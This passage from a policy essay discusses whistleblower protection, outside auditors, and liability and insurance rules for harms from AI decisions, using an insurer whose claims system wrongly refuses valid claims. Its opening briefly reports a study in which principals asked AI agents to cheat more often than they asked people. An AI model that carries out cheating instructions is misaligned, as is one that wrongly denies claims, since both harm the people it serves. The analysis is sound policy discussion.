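Observers flagged worse instructions more often, and it made no difference whether the principal had addressed a person or an AI. Principals asked AI agents for more cheating, so they were flagged more often when they delegated to AI. Together with the agents' behavior, the extra flagging completely offset the additional harm from delegating to AI.

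This result is encouraging, but the observers had an easier task than most employees. They saw the instruction, flagging always worked, and nobody could retaliate against them. At the insurer, only the engineer and the manager know how the target determined the cutoff. The clinician sees a summary and a button, so she has little to report. Purcell and colleagues conclude that their findings support protection for whistleblowers. Giving employees access to the instructions matters as much, because even with protection they can report only what they know.

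Whistleblower protection depends heavily on where someone works and what she reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose jobs involve managing serious safety risks at companies that develop the most advanced models. It covers reports of violations of the act and of dangers from catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. An engineer who warned that a claims system was refusing valid claims would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not of harmful conduct that is legal. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

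Legal protection doesn't prevent managers from looking for the person who complained. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. This was an early use of the Senior Managers Regime against the head of a bank, though Staley kept his job until 2021.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can look for problems that no employee has reported. Reuters reported this month that six companies in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29.

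The commitments are voluntary, so a company could miss a date without breaking the law. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so it is unclear what they will measure at first. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. Congress faced this problem with financial audits after Enron collapsed, and in 2002 it barred the auditors of public companies from selling those companies many other services and made them report to a committee of independent directors. The Accord covers only companies that build AI or its chips, so it would not have anyone check how many of an insurer's refusals were wrong.

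### How these rules can go wrong

Heavy liability can make an organization too cautious. Under the multiplied damages described above, a wrong refusal would cost the insurer $100,000 whenever the patient sued. If the larger sum led every wronged patient to sue, the insurer would save money by paying any $20,000 claim with more than a one-in-five chance of being valid, and everyone's premiums would rise. This is a good reason to prefer finding and paying the patients who never claimed, rather than multiplying damages. Strict liability should apply equally to refusals by clinicians, because if it covered only the AI, the insurer might go back to a human process that made more mistakes.

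Liability insurance can have the opposite effect. Suppose wrong refusals cost the insurer $4 million a year in damages, and $500,000 of extra testing would halve that. Without coverage, testing saves it a net $1.5 million. With a policy that pays all the damages for a fixed premium, it would spend the $500,000 and save nothing. The incentive returns if the premium depends on measured error rates, or if the insurer must pay the first part of every loss itself. Banning coverage could leave victims of a small developer with nobody who can pay. Britain does, however, bar financial firms from paying an executive's FCA fine or insuring her against it.

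The threat of a personal fine may also drive good candidates away, and a cynical company could fill the role with someone it would not mind losing. The reasonable-steps test gives careful people some protection. To deal with expendable owners, regulators have to check who held power in practice as well as who was named. The FCA's enforcement guidance allows for this by considering how a firm actually divided responsibilities as well as how it did so on paper. If the insurer's owner had no power over the cutoff and the manager did, the regulator should treat the manager as responsible too. The insurer could also hold back part of the bonus of everyone who gained from the savings target until the appeals were in, so that replacing the owner would not protect the others.
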